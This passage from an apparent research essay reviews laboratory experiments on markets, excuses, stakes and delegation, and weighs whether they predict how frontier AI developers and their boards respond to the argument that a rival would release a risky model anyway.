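Consumers who were more willing to buy from the higher-wage, higher-price firm in the laboratory market were also more likely to have chosen the fair-trade bar, and to pay extra for fair trade afterwards. In 2018 the researchers took this as support for the view that laboratory markets capture how people behave in comparable situations outside. They then collected another sample, ten years after the original one. *Fairness in markets and market experiments* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler, 2024) reports that neither correlation was statistically significant in the new sample, and concludes that the relationship is weak at best.

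A non-significant result does not prove that there is no link, and attitudes to fair trade may have changed in ten years. Still, this was a favourable test, because the laboratory market was designed to resemble the real one, the students were real consumers, and both settings involved a real bar of chocolate. The mouse experiments resemble frontier AI development much less closely than this experiment resembled buying chocolate. Engelmann and colleagues also chose not to analyse the participants who played firms, because competition left those participants little room to act on their preferences. Developers are in the firms' position, so we would have learned little about them even from a successful replication.

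Other comparisons of social preference games with behaviour in the field have had mixed results. In an overview cited by Engelmann and colleagues, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez argue that this may be partly because researchers often correlate an abstract game with an everyday act that has only an arbitrary connection to it. For example, someone who keeps the money in a sharing game may still volunteer at weekends.

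All the tests that correlate individual behaviour measure whether people who are kinder in the laboratory are also kinder outside it. The replacement argument depends instead on whether the same person becomes more willing to cause harm when someone else would cause it anyway. That could be true of almost everyone even if each person's kindness varied from one setting to the next. The failed correlations therefore don't refute the mouse results, but they do suggest that an AI executive's behaviour in a moral experiment would be a poor predictor of their decisions at work.

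### A market with a broad sample of Germans

Most experiments on morals in markets have used students, but Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, ran one online with 2,576 members of a German consumer panel. Each market had about 300 sellers and 300 buyers, and each seller held one coupon. If the coupon went unsold, the researchers gave UNICEF €18, enough for 50 doses of measles vaccine. If it sold, the buyer received the €18 and paid the seller out of it, and UNICEF received nothing. Everyone decided only once.

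In the basic version, 39% of buyers and sellers entered the market. Across all versions 33% did, so two-thirds gave up any chance of a profit. People who described themselves as altruistic, or who said they shopped ethically, entered less often. This links the choice to attitudes people hold outside the experiment, although questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than behaviour.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 99% of possible trades that students made in the open vaccine market run by Ziegler and colleagues. The German participants decided once, could trade at most one coupon, and would have cancelled a donation twelve times as large. A German seller who stayed out also knew that her own coupon would pay for vaccines, even if a rival sold to the buyer she might have served. A fairer comparison is with the Zurich students who made a single decision about leprosy operations.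 About 41% of them would take 10 francs or less, which is close to the German figure. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since a German trader could enter the market and still hold out for a high price, but the comparison provides no evidence that students behave much worse than other people.

Another version of the German market comes closer to the developers' situation. Traders could choose to stay out only if a certain share of participants, which they named, stayed out too. Just over half (52%) refused to trade whatever the others did, 24% traded whatever the others did, and 23% named a share. Riehm and colleagues interpret the conditional choices as a wish to follow the social norm, though some traders may have thought that refusing was pointless unless others refused as well. The most commonly named shares were 50% and 60%, and fewer than 5% asked for 80% or 90%. So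 many people were already refusing that most of these conditions were met, and only 25% of traders entered the market.

In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic made its own slowdown depend on its frontier rivals, which is a stricter condition than nearly all of these participants set. The stricter condition may be justified, because a single reckless AI company might cause most of the harm by itself, whereas a few people who carry on in a market of 600 do limited damage. But a strict condition is also less likely to be met.

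### One question, 45 experiments

All these studies are limited because each team chose one way to turn a broad question into an experiment. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much that choice matters. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs, randomly assigning 18,123 people among them. Every design had one group that competed and one that did not.

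The designs had little else in common. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competition group earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival, which gave them a reason to lie. In another, people competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, researchers awarded symbolic medals and then let participants raise or lower one another's pay.

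On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The pooled effect, measured as Cohen's d, was −0.086. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical variation between individuals, and by convention even 0.2 counts as small. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.144 to −0.027, so the average effect is probably not zero. But the results varied far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of the true effect across designs (τ) is 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect.

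A confidence interval describes the average over many designs. Someone who wants to know what competition will do in one new setting needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the spread between settings. It is roughly

mean ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

The width of the confidence interval gives the standard error of the mean: (0.144 − 0.027) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.030. The margin on either side of the mean is then 1.96 × √(0.030² + 0.169²) ≈ 0.336. The true effect in a new setting should therefore lie between about −0.42 and 0.25, a range that includes both considerable moral damage from competition and an improvement in behaviour. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three new designs out of ten.

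Running many more experiments of the same kind would barely narrow the interval. The standard error (SE) would approach zero, but the variation between studies (τ) would remain, so the interval would still run from about −0.42 to 0.25. The range of likely results for a single new study is even wider because it also includes that study's sampling error. Huber and colleagues put this range at −0.48 to 0.31 for a study of typical size.

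In the same units, the mouse experiment's 12.6-point difference is about −0.25, and the 18.6-point difference in the charity version is about −0.38. Neither would be unusual in a distribution this wide, even though its average is close to zero. Replaceability is a narrower treatment than competition, and it may well have a larger and more consistent effect. The group experiments and the vaccine markets at least found effects in the same direction. But nobody seems to have asked dozens of independent teams to test replaceability, and a handful of designs, each chosen by the researchers who ran it, is too few to measure how much the effect varies across designs.

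### What this implies for a boardroom

The formula assumes that the new setting is drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, which a boardroom is not. All 45 designs ran online, for small sums, among strangers recruited through a site that pays people to take part in research. Directors know one another, act for a company, and can take advice before they decide. Huber and colleagues warn that effects in laboratories or in the field might differ systematically from theirs, and that their entry rules may have made the designs more alike than those in the wider literature.

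Forecasters should therefore treat the interval from −0.42 to 0.25 as the minimum uncertainty. An earlier project by Landy and colleagues, which Huber and colleagues use as a comparison, found an average τ of about 0.4 for four hypotheses in psychology. With that τ, the prediction interval would run from −0.87 to 0.70, which is too wide to predict much. Nobody knows the right τ for decisions in a boardroom, because the sample didn't include any.

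The laboratory results on the replacement excuse give a reason to suspect that replaceability weakens restraint at AI companies, but that suspicion needs evidence from the companies themselves before it can support a forecast. It would therefore be wrong to say that an AI company with a close rival is 13 or 19 percentage points more likely to release a dangerous model than one without.

The design of these experiments may also be a bigger problem than their use of students instead of executives, which is the usual complaint. List describes work by Holzmeister and colleagues, who drew on 86 studies of how research results vary and found that differences in design and analysis accounted for much more of the variation than differences between groups of subjects. The heads of AI companies may be more unusual than any group in that comparison. Even so, recruiting them for the mouse experiment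 would not change the €10, the privacy or the certainty of the harm.

It is less clear which of those features matter most. Huber and colleagues sorted their designs by the kind of moral behaviour measured, whether winning paid money, and whether behaving badly helped a participant win. Together, these three features accounted for only 6.4% of the spread. The researchers recommend experiments that change one feature at a time.

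## Do uncertain victims and very large stakes change the result?

People in the mouse experiments knew that a selfish choice would kill a mouse, and they were in no danger themselves. A frontier developer that releases a risky model may harm nobody or a very large number of people, including its own staff, and experts disagree about the odds. The developer also stands to gain or lose billions of dollars. These differences could change how readily a developer accepts a risk to others, and how much it matters that a rival would take the same risk.

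### One victim or many

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) built a laboratory market in which sellers could offer a harmful product that cost nothing to make or a harmless one that cost 10 units. Buyers valued both at 50 units. Each sale of the harmful product took 60 units from a third person outside the trade. Purely selfish traders would have traded only the harmful product, but about 45% of the products sold were harmless, and that share was stable over the 24 rounds.

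*On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2019) used the same kind of market to compare a harm concentrated on one person with a harm spread among many. Spreading the harm changed the traders' behaviour only slightly, which counts against the idea that people stop caring about a harm once each victim bears only a little of it. In an AI catastrophe, however, each victim might lose everything, so the question is whether people care more as the number of victims grows.

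*One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people choose differently when more people bear the cost. One person, the decider, chose how many units of a good to provide. Each unit benefited the decider, a poorer receiver or both, and took a fixed amount from every member of a group of payers, so the total cost grew with the size of the group, which was 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016) reports that deciders provided less when four people paid instead of one, but that increasing the group beyond four made no difference on average. In one game, the decider and the receiver each gained 1 per unit and each payer lost 1. With 32 payers, deciders provided 5.6 units on average, so the decider and the receiver together gained 11.2 and the payers together lost 179.2.

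The result was the same when the decider gained nothing, so selfishness does not explain it. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that about 65% of people are insensitive to group size in some way. These people care about the payers but ignore how many there are. About a quarter of those who were most generous to a single poor person also took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and spread across many people. People may ignore group size because they imagine a typical member of the group and respond to that person's loss.

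Poor arithmetic is not a good explanation either. In *Us and Them* (2014), an earlier version with 383 Munich students and up to 40 payers, deciders saw the whole group's payoff on screen before they chose. Their average choice was still the same with 40 payers as with 3.

This matters for the replacement argument. By the rule that Falk and colleagues used for the mouse groups, rewritten in terms of r, a person for whom the harm weighs c times as much as the gain goes ahead if

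r ≥ 1 − 1/c.

The larger the harm is relative to the gain, the more certain a developer must be that a rival would do the same thing. If the harm weighs five times as much as the gain, going ahead is justified only if the replacement probability, r, is at least 0.8. If it weighs a thousand times as much, r must be at least 0.999. A developer that gave every victim full weight could therefore hardly ever defend a catastrophic risk by saying that a rival would very probably take it, but one that felt a million deaths about as strongly as five might accept an r of 0.8.

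This flat response to the number of victims pushes developers towards less restraint than the size of the harm would justify, but the evidence comes from groups of up to 40 people who each lost a little money. Nobody has tested whether the response stays flat for thousands or millions of deaths. Companies can also employ people to estimate the total harm, although seeing the total did not make the Munich students more sensitive to it.

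Nobody can name the victims of a future AI accident, and that probably matters too. An AI company can't show its board anything comparable to the video of dying mice. Schumacher and colleagues cite a study by Kogut and Ritov in which people gave more to help one victim than to help a group of eight when they judged the two cases separately.

Several of the replacement experiments, however, may overstate how easily people accept direct harm to others. They measured harm as a donation that a charity did not receive, whereas the victims of an AI accident would lose something they already had. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, covers experiments in which people divided losses of money, time or physical well-being. Those who could impose any division they liked left the other person significantly better off when sharing losses than when sharing gains.

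### Risk as an excuse

A developer can doubt both that a rival would hold back and that the model is dangerous. The second doubt may be honest, since nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. But *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) found that people give a risk more weight when doing so lets them keep money.

Exley first accounted for differences in generosity. Each of 100 Stanford students made a series of choices between $10 for themselves and a growing donation to the American Red Cross. The point at which a student switched to the donation showed the amount, X, that the student valued as highly as the $10. The median X was $16. Exley then replaced the certain payments with lotteries, which paid either $10 to the student or X to the Red Cross with a stated probability and otherwise paid nothing.

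The students valued each lottery in two kinds of choice. In the first, both options benefited the same party, for example a risky donation or a smaller certain one, so a student could not keep any money by exaggerating the risk. In the second, students chose between a risky donation and certain money for themselves, or between a risky payment to themselves and a certain donation. Someone with consistent attitudes to risk would discount a lottery by the same percentage in both kinds of choice.

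The students discounted a risky donation more heavily when their own money was at stake. A 5% chance that the Red Cross would get nothing lowered the value they placed on a donation by 8% when the alternative was another donation, but by 32% when the alternative was money for themselves. Suppose a student valued a certain $16 donation as highly as $10 in cash. If the donation became only 95% likely, she would need $9.20 to give it up with an 8% discount, but only $6.80 with a 32% discount. The $2.40 difference measures how much she used the small risk as an excuse.

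Students were also less put off by risks to their own payments when the alternative was a donation. With even odds, they discounted their own lottery by about 40% and the charity's by about 60%, compared with about 50% for each when their own payment didn't conflict with the charity's. Exley left 42 students out of the main analysis because they would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation, so the main result describes people who care at least somewhat about the charity. The pattern was the same in a further study of 44 students, in which another participant took the charity's place, so distrust of the Red Cross is an unlikely explanation.

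Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated Exley's experiment in Pittsburgh with a local children's hospital as the charity. When risky donations competed with students' own money, students valued the donations 4.7 percentage points less on average (p = 0.031), compared with 9.8 points less in the original. The rise in the value they placed on their own lotteries shrank from 5.3 points to 2.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The new sample had only 56 usable participants, enough to detect effects of the original size but not effects much smaller than that. It is therefore reasonable to believe that people use risks to others as an excuse to keep money for themselves, with an effect perhaps half as large as Exley reported. It remains uncertain whether they also place more value on their own lotteries.

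In both studies, people used the charity's risk as an excuse not to give mainly when a donation was likely to go through, and much less when it had a small chance of success. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at a few per cent faces the second kind of choice, since holding back has only a small chance of preventing anything. The experiments give more reason to expect the excuse where harm is nearly certain, such as when a company is almost sure that users will abuse a weakened safeguard but stresses the small chance that they won't.

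The two doubts also multiply. Suppose a release has a probability q of causing a harm H, and a rival would make an equally dangerous release with probability r if the developer held back. Holding back then prevents an expected harm of

q × (1 − r) × H.

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.9, holding back prevents a hundredth of H on average. If H is a million deaths, that is still 10,000 deaths. But a developer who applies both discounts, and does not scale the harm with the number of victims, will conclude that there is almost nothing left to prevent. Researchers have studied each of these mistakes separately in the laboratory, and their combination may be the most important difference between deciding to let a mouse die and deciding to risk a catastrophe.

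A developer's uncertainty is also partly its own choice, because it decides which dangerous abilities to test for and how hard to look. Having no evidence of danger is therefore a good defence only if the company looked for some. Ahumada and colleagues repeated an experiment by Dana and colleagues (2007) in which people could avoid learning how their decision would affect someone else. People with that option behaved more selfishly. The effect was about as large as in the original and the sample of 213 was much bigger, so this evidence is stronger than Exley's.

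Ahumada and colleagues found no sign that the same people use excuses of every sort, though they had hoped to and Exley's data had suggested they would. A student who exploited risk was no more likely than others to avoid information. Showing that a developer holds one convenient belief may therefore reveal little about whether its claims about its rivals are also excuses.

### What larger sums do to people

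"Stakes" can mean what a developer gains, the harm it does to others, or the danger it faces itself. Most experiments on stake size have varied the amount of money involved, and a larger amount usually raises both what the decider can keep and what the other person can lose.

The simplest of these is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with another who has no say. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 18 comparisons of dictator games with lower and higher stakes. People gave away a slightly smaller share when more money was at stake. The effect had a Cohen's d of about 0.14, roughly half the size of the group effect in the mouse experiment.

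However, the sums were small, with a higher stake of $20 in the median dictator study. The effect size (d) also seemed to grow by about 0.24 for every tenfold increase in the gap between the stakes. Larney and colleagues estimate that a large effect (d = 0.8) would require one stake to be more than a thousand times the other.

The largest difference in stakes in their dictator data was a factor of 100, in a study by Leibbrandt and colleagues whose top prize was worth about 100 days' wages in Bangladesh. Higher stakes made players far less generous when they were giving money (d = 1.10), but had no clear effect when they were taking it from the other player (d = −0.10). Each version had only 45 participants, so the contrast may be due to chance. But taking is the closer parallel to harming someone, so the disagreement at the highest stakes complicates any forecast about AI. *Does stake size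 matter in trust games*, also set in rural Bangladesh, reports that players trusted each other with a smaller share of their money as the stakes rose, but most still sent substantial amounts when the stakes were very large.

In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Larney and colleagues found that the size of the stakes had almost no effect on offers (d = 0.02). This is weak evidence that players act on principle, since a selfish player also has a reason to make a fair offer when a refusal would lose them a large sum. Refusals are more informative about AI developers, because a person who refuses gives up money on principle, as a company does when it turns down a profitable but objectionable contract.

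In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues raised the stakes 1,000-fold in Indian villages, from about $0.41 to $410. They also encouraged low offers so that there would be enough of them to refuse. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the study, people refused more than a quarter of the offers when the stakes were about a month's income. At about a year's income, they refused one offer out of 24. That sample is small. Even if people tended to refuse 15% of such offers, a sample of 24 would contain one refusal or none about one time in ten. Still, the fall is what we would expect if most principles give way when enough money is at stake.

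By contrast, *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1995) found that responders in Indonesia were just as willing to refuse a given percentage at high stakes as at low ones, even though the stakes reached three times what participants spent in a month. The two studies are compatible if many people will give up several months' spending on principle but not a year's income. The difference may also be partly because proposers in Indonesia became slightly less selfish as the stakes rose, which left fewer insulting offers to refuse.

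Experiments on honesty suggest why larger sums sometimes don't make people more dishonest. In *Incentives and cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) had people roll a die in private and paid them for reporting a particular number. Raising the prize from $1 to as much as $50 did not lead to more lying. In another version, people thought of a number before they rolled and then reported whether the two matched, so nobody could expose a lie. Higher prizes did increase lying in that version. Apparently, the fear of looking like a liar had held people back in the first version, and that fear grew with the prize.

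In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues found that more money could even make people more honest. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, police stations and other institutions in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Keeping a fuller wallet apparently felt more like theft. Staff were also more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner, so concern for the victim played a part.

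Larger sums therefore weaken morality most clearly when people share out a windfall, decide whether to reject an enormous but unfair offer, or can lie without being detected. They weaken it least when a bigger gain also makes the act look worse, to others or to the person doing it. The replacement argument matters here because it gives people a reason to think the act is less bad. Staff at a hotel desk could not say that someone else was about to steal the wallet anyway. If they could have, keeping a fuller wallet might have felt less like theft, but neither study tested this.

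### From ten euros to billions of dollars

If all 128 group members in the mouse experiment had taken the money, the experimenters would have paid out €1,280. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. That is about $1.3 billion a week, roughly a million times the €1,280. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter.

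It is tempting to put such figures into the trend that Larney and colleagues found for dictator games. Going from $10 to $17 billion multiplies the stakes by 1.7 billion, or about 9.2 powers of ten, and the fitted line gives

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × 9.2 ≈ 2.2.

If the effect were that large, hardly anyone with billions at stake would be as generous as the average person with $10. But the line is based on comparisons of stakes no more than 100 times apart, and the slope could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The calculation shows how far the evidence is from the relevant range, and it is too unreliable to use as a forecast. Revenue is also not the decision-maker's private gain, and pausing a new model would not stop sales of existing ones.

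The cost of a delay is a better measure of what a developer gives up by holding back. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball described this cost in June 2026 when he criticised US government limits on who could use new models (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and that a developer recovers a significant part of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay uses up some of that time, though Ball gave no dollar figure for the loss.

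Suppose a model sells best for 16 weeks, until a rival overtakes it. If the developer waits four weeks to release it and the rival does not wait, the developer loses a quarter of that period. If the rival also waits four weeks, the whole period moves back and the developer loses much less. Much of the cost of holding back therefore depends on what rivals do. No laboratory subject's cost depended on other people's choices in this way. A person who refused €10 to save a mouse gave up €10 whatever the others chose.

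Anthropic's spending commitments make a delay more dangerous for the company. Fortune reports that its filing lists about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. At the third-quarter rate, the company would need about 13 years to earn $895 billion in revenue. It is counting on rapid growth, and a long pause could threaten its ability to pay. Subjects who turned down the experimenters' money were no poorer than before, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who must choose between harming others and financial ruin.

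Having more to gain is also different from being rich. *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2020) found that raising consumers' incomes in an experimental market increased the share of products they bought that did no harm to others. A company with steady profits might similarly spend more on safety, but one that has already committed its future revenue has little freedom to do so, even if its sales are high.

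Large private gains probably push developers towards accepting more risk. They don't necessarily make the replacement argument more influential, since replaceability mattered most for the least profitable trades in the vaccine markets. If a developer would accept the risk for billions of dollars alone, its leaders may talk a lot about rivals even though rivals have little effect on their decisions.

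Larger harm works against this, at least for people who respond to it. If the gain and the harm both grow a millionfold, the ratio c stays the same, and so does the replacement probability a person needs to go ahead. The result then depends on which of the two grows faster in the decider's mind. Money loses some of its value as people get more of it, which should favour restraint. But Schumacher and colleagues' results suggest that concern for victims levels off much sooner, after only a handful of people. On that evidence, people would be more likely to go ahead as the stakes grow, but this applies experiments on small sums of money to a question about mass death, and none of the replacement experiments has increased both the gain and the harm.

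### When the decider is also a possible victim

The leaders of a frontier developer and their families would be among the victims of a sufficiently large AI catastrophe, whereas nobody who took €10 in the mouse experiment was in danger from the gas. This ought to make the leaders more careful than any laboratory subject, since even a completely selfish person has a reason to avoid such a catastrophe.

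The replacement argument weakens this reason just as it weakens concern for others. Suppose an executive thinks that a release has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a rival would make an equally dangerous release with probability 0.9 if the company held back. The executive's risk of death is 10% if the company goes ahead and 9% (0.9 × 10%) if it holds back. Holding back therefore lowers the executive's own risk by one percentage point. A 1% risk of death is still very large by the standards of ordinary working life, but the reduction is a tenth of what it would be if the company had no rivals.

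If the rival's model is more dangerous, an executive who wants to survive may even have reason to move faster. If that model has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, holding back leaves a risk of 0.9 × 15%, or 13.5%, and the executive is safer if the company goes first. In the mouse experiment, taking the money was selfish and refusing it was kind, so each choice revealed something about the person's motives. Here, someone who cared only about their own survival would make the same choice as someone who cared about everybody, provided they believed the same things about the rival. Their decision would therefore reveal very little about their morals beyond what they estimated r and the rival's safety to be.

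The executive's own exposure may still restrain the company more than the number of other people at risk does. If concern for a group hardly grows after the first few members, a leader may think mainly of a few people close to them. This is speculation, and it is hard to test in an experiment. An experiment on an AI race does give players a private risk of a setback, but they can lose only what they have in the game. Andersen and colleagues went further than most by offering villagers a year's income, but the participants were dividing the researchers' money and could not lose any of their own.

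## Do company roles and public scrutiny restrain the excuse?

Unlike the subjects of the replacement experiments, the chief executive of a frontier developer acts on behalf of a company, answers to a board and may see the decision reported in the news the next day. Acting for a company could make people either more or less careful about harming others. In an experiment from the 1970s, groups playing the role of a company's board made a decision that hardly anyone endorsed when asked privately.

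### A drug company's board

In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) had groups of seven play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, in a case based on real events. Upjohn earned about $18 million a year in the United States from the antibiotic Panalba. Scientists estimated that the drug caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and the Food and Drug Administration planned to ban it. Each board had 45 minutes to choose one of five options, ranging from an immediate recall to fighting the ban through the courts and political contacts.

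None of the 57 boards in the basic version recalled the drug, and 79% fought the ban, as the real company had done. When Armstrong described that decision to 71 other people, 97% called it socially irresponsible, and 2% said they would have made it as chairman.

The replacement argument cannot explain these decisions. Upjohn's rivals sold drugs that worked just as well, cost about the same and had virtually no serious side effects, so patients would have switched to something safer. In the harm model, H_rival was close to zero, so keeping Panalba on sale added all of H_own, whatever the value of r.

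Armstrong then varied what he told the directors about their duty. He told 41 boards that their duty was to maximise profits for stockholders, and showed them only what stockholders would lose under each option. Of these boards, 76% fought the ban, about the same share as when he said nothing about duties. He told another 57 boards to consider every group that contributes to the firm, including customers and employees, and gave them a table of each group's losses. According to the table, fighting the ban instead of recalling the drug would save stockholders $16 million and cost customers $33.8 million. Only 23% of these boards fought the ban, and 12% recalled the drug.

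In the final version, 59 boards saw the same table, and representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community held four of the seven seats. Of these boards, 22% fought the ban and 29% recalled the drug.

The table had no such effect without the change in duties. Boards that saw everyone's losses but read nothing about their duties were more likely to make the worst choice, though that difference could be due to chance. Armstrong concluded that the duties and the table worked only together.

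Nobody died or lost money in this exercise, and most of the players were management students, though those on courses for older managers did about as badly as the rest. Besides changing the directors' duties, the version with representatives removed several large shareholders and two of the three directors whom Armstrong's instructions had made favourable to Panalba. The customers' representative read that the press would report her decisions widely, so some of the improvement may have come from publicity.

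### Handing the decision to someone else

Executives can also leave an unpleasant decision to others. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly chose how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to choose for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who delegates feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. An agent can also use the replacement argument, since an employer who wants to keep the money can hire somebody else. An engineer who dislikes a project at an AI company is in much the same position.

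In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much punishment people avoid by delegating. Students in Zurich, in groups of four, shared 20 points worth 3 Swiss francs each. Player A could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split, with 9 points each for A and player B and 1 point for each of the other two. A could also let B choose. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

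When player A made the unfair choice personally, punishment took away 4.27 of A's points on average. When A delegated and player B made the same choice, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96, so delegating reduced A's punishment by about 69%. In another version, A could delegate only to a die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. A lost 2.98 points when the die chose that split, compared with 4.64 for choosing it personally, so delegating to a die reduced punishment less than delegating to another player.

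Only 17% of students delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. The threat of punishment also reduced the share of groups with an unfair result, from 80% to 39% when delegation was allowed and from 65% to 38% when it was not. Under that threat, delegation shielded the person who delegated but made almost no difference to how often results were unfair, because most delegates chose fairly. Each version had only 32 to 36 groups, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

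Bartling and Fischbacher also found that the strongest predictor of punishment was how much a player's action had raised the probability of the unfair result. It did better than the result itself or the player's apparent intentions. If the public judges AI companies in the same way, a release that raises the chance of some harm from zero to 100% should attract far more blame than one that raises it from 90% to 100%. However, player B had actually made the unfair choice, whereas a developer that uses the replacement argument is citing something its rival has not yet done.

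### When one person can prevent the harm

In the groups of eight studied by Falk and colleagues, all the mice died if even one person took the money. Inside a company, one person may be enough to prevent a harm, for example by reporting a concealed danger to a regulator. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2022) examines when a group is more likely than one person to take such a step.

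In his model, acting costs c, and a person who cares about the outcome values it at b, which is greater than c. A share γ of people care this much. One person alone therefore acts with probability γ. In a group of n people, each may hope that someone else will pay the cost. If enough people care, they end up at the point where acting and waiting are equally attractive, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

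1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

Suppose two employees see evidence of a danger and c is 40% of b. If 90% of employees care enough to act, the formula puts the chance of a report at 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, which is lower than the 0.9 chance with one witness. If only 30% care, they cannot rely on each other, so everyone who cares acts. The chance of a report is then 0.3 with one witness and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 with two.

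Campos-Mercade tested the idea by letting people pay €3 so that a stranger would receive €5. Among those who were willing to pay alone, 52% paid in a pair drawn mostly from generous people, compared with 69% in a pair drawn mostly from ungenerous people. Groups did worse than individuals only when about five in six of their potential members were willing to pay alone. He found a similar threshold, at about 80%, in 80 earlier experiments on whether bystanders help, but warned that random error would produce part of that pattern.

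A company full of conscientious people may therefore be slightly less likely to raise the alarm than a single conscientious employee. In most companies, however, the more likely problem is that too few people will accept the consequences of objecting, and in that case additional witnesses help.

When a board votes, a single director usually cannot block the decision. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to do something immoral. The more votes the act required, the more often people voted for it, even when their own vote decided the result. Feess and colleagues attribute this partly to shared guilt.

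A stricter voting rule could still prevent harm. Suppose each of three directors would independently support a dangerous release with probability 0.5 if one vote were enough. The chance of a release would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If requiring all three votes raised each director's probability of support to 0.7, the chance of a release would still fall to 0.7³, or about 34%. No such rule requires rival developers to agree before one of them releases a model.

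### How the developers are governed

The frontier developers differ in who chooses their directors and what those directors must consider. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and preferred shareholders elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, had the right to elect the other four. The trust can also block company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

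The trust thus has as many seats as the representatives had on Armstrong's most responsible boards. But its directors do not represent any particular group of possible victims, and one of its four seats was vacant in October. If its three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive would have broken the tie. As loops also points out, the trust agreement is not public, which makes it hard to judge how secure the trust's powers are. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put more pressure on the arrangement.

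The founders have a separate source of power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's October filing, a single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. This weakens one form of the replacement argument, that shareholders would dismiss any leader who held back for long and appoint someone who would not. Founders with most of the votes and a board chosen mainly by a trust cannot make that argument as easily as the head of an ordinary company can.

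But they still need investors' money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) suggests that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty is broader than the one that restrained Armstrong's boards, which he told to consider only the groups that contributed to the firm. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside those groups. But only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises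 to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room".

Armstrong's results also suggest that a broader duty works best when directors can see how much harm each option would do. Armstrong invented the figures in his table, whereas an AI company's board has to rely on disputed estimates, often from staff whose own model is under review.

In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints its directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

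Such a committee could be the one objector who prevents a harm, or the delegate who takes the blame if executives defend a risky release by saying the committee approved it. Much depends on what its members gain from a release. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, player B received the same large payment as player A from an unfair choice. A committee whose members earn nothing from a release has less reason to approve it than player B had to choose unfairly.

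Formal powers may also be hard to use. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The staff could make that threat because Microsoft was ready to hire them, so competition between developers can weaken a board.

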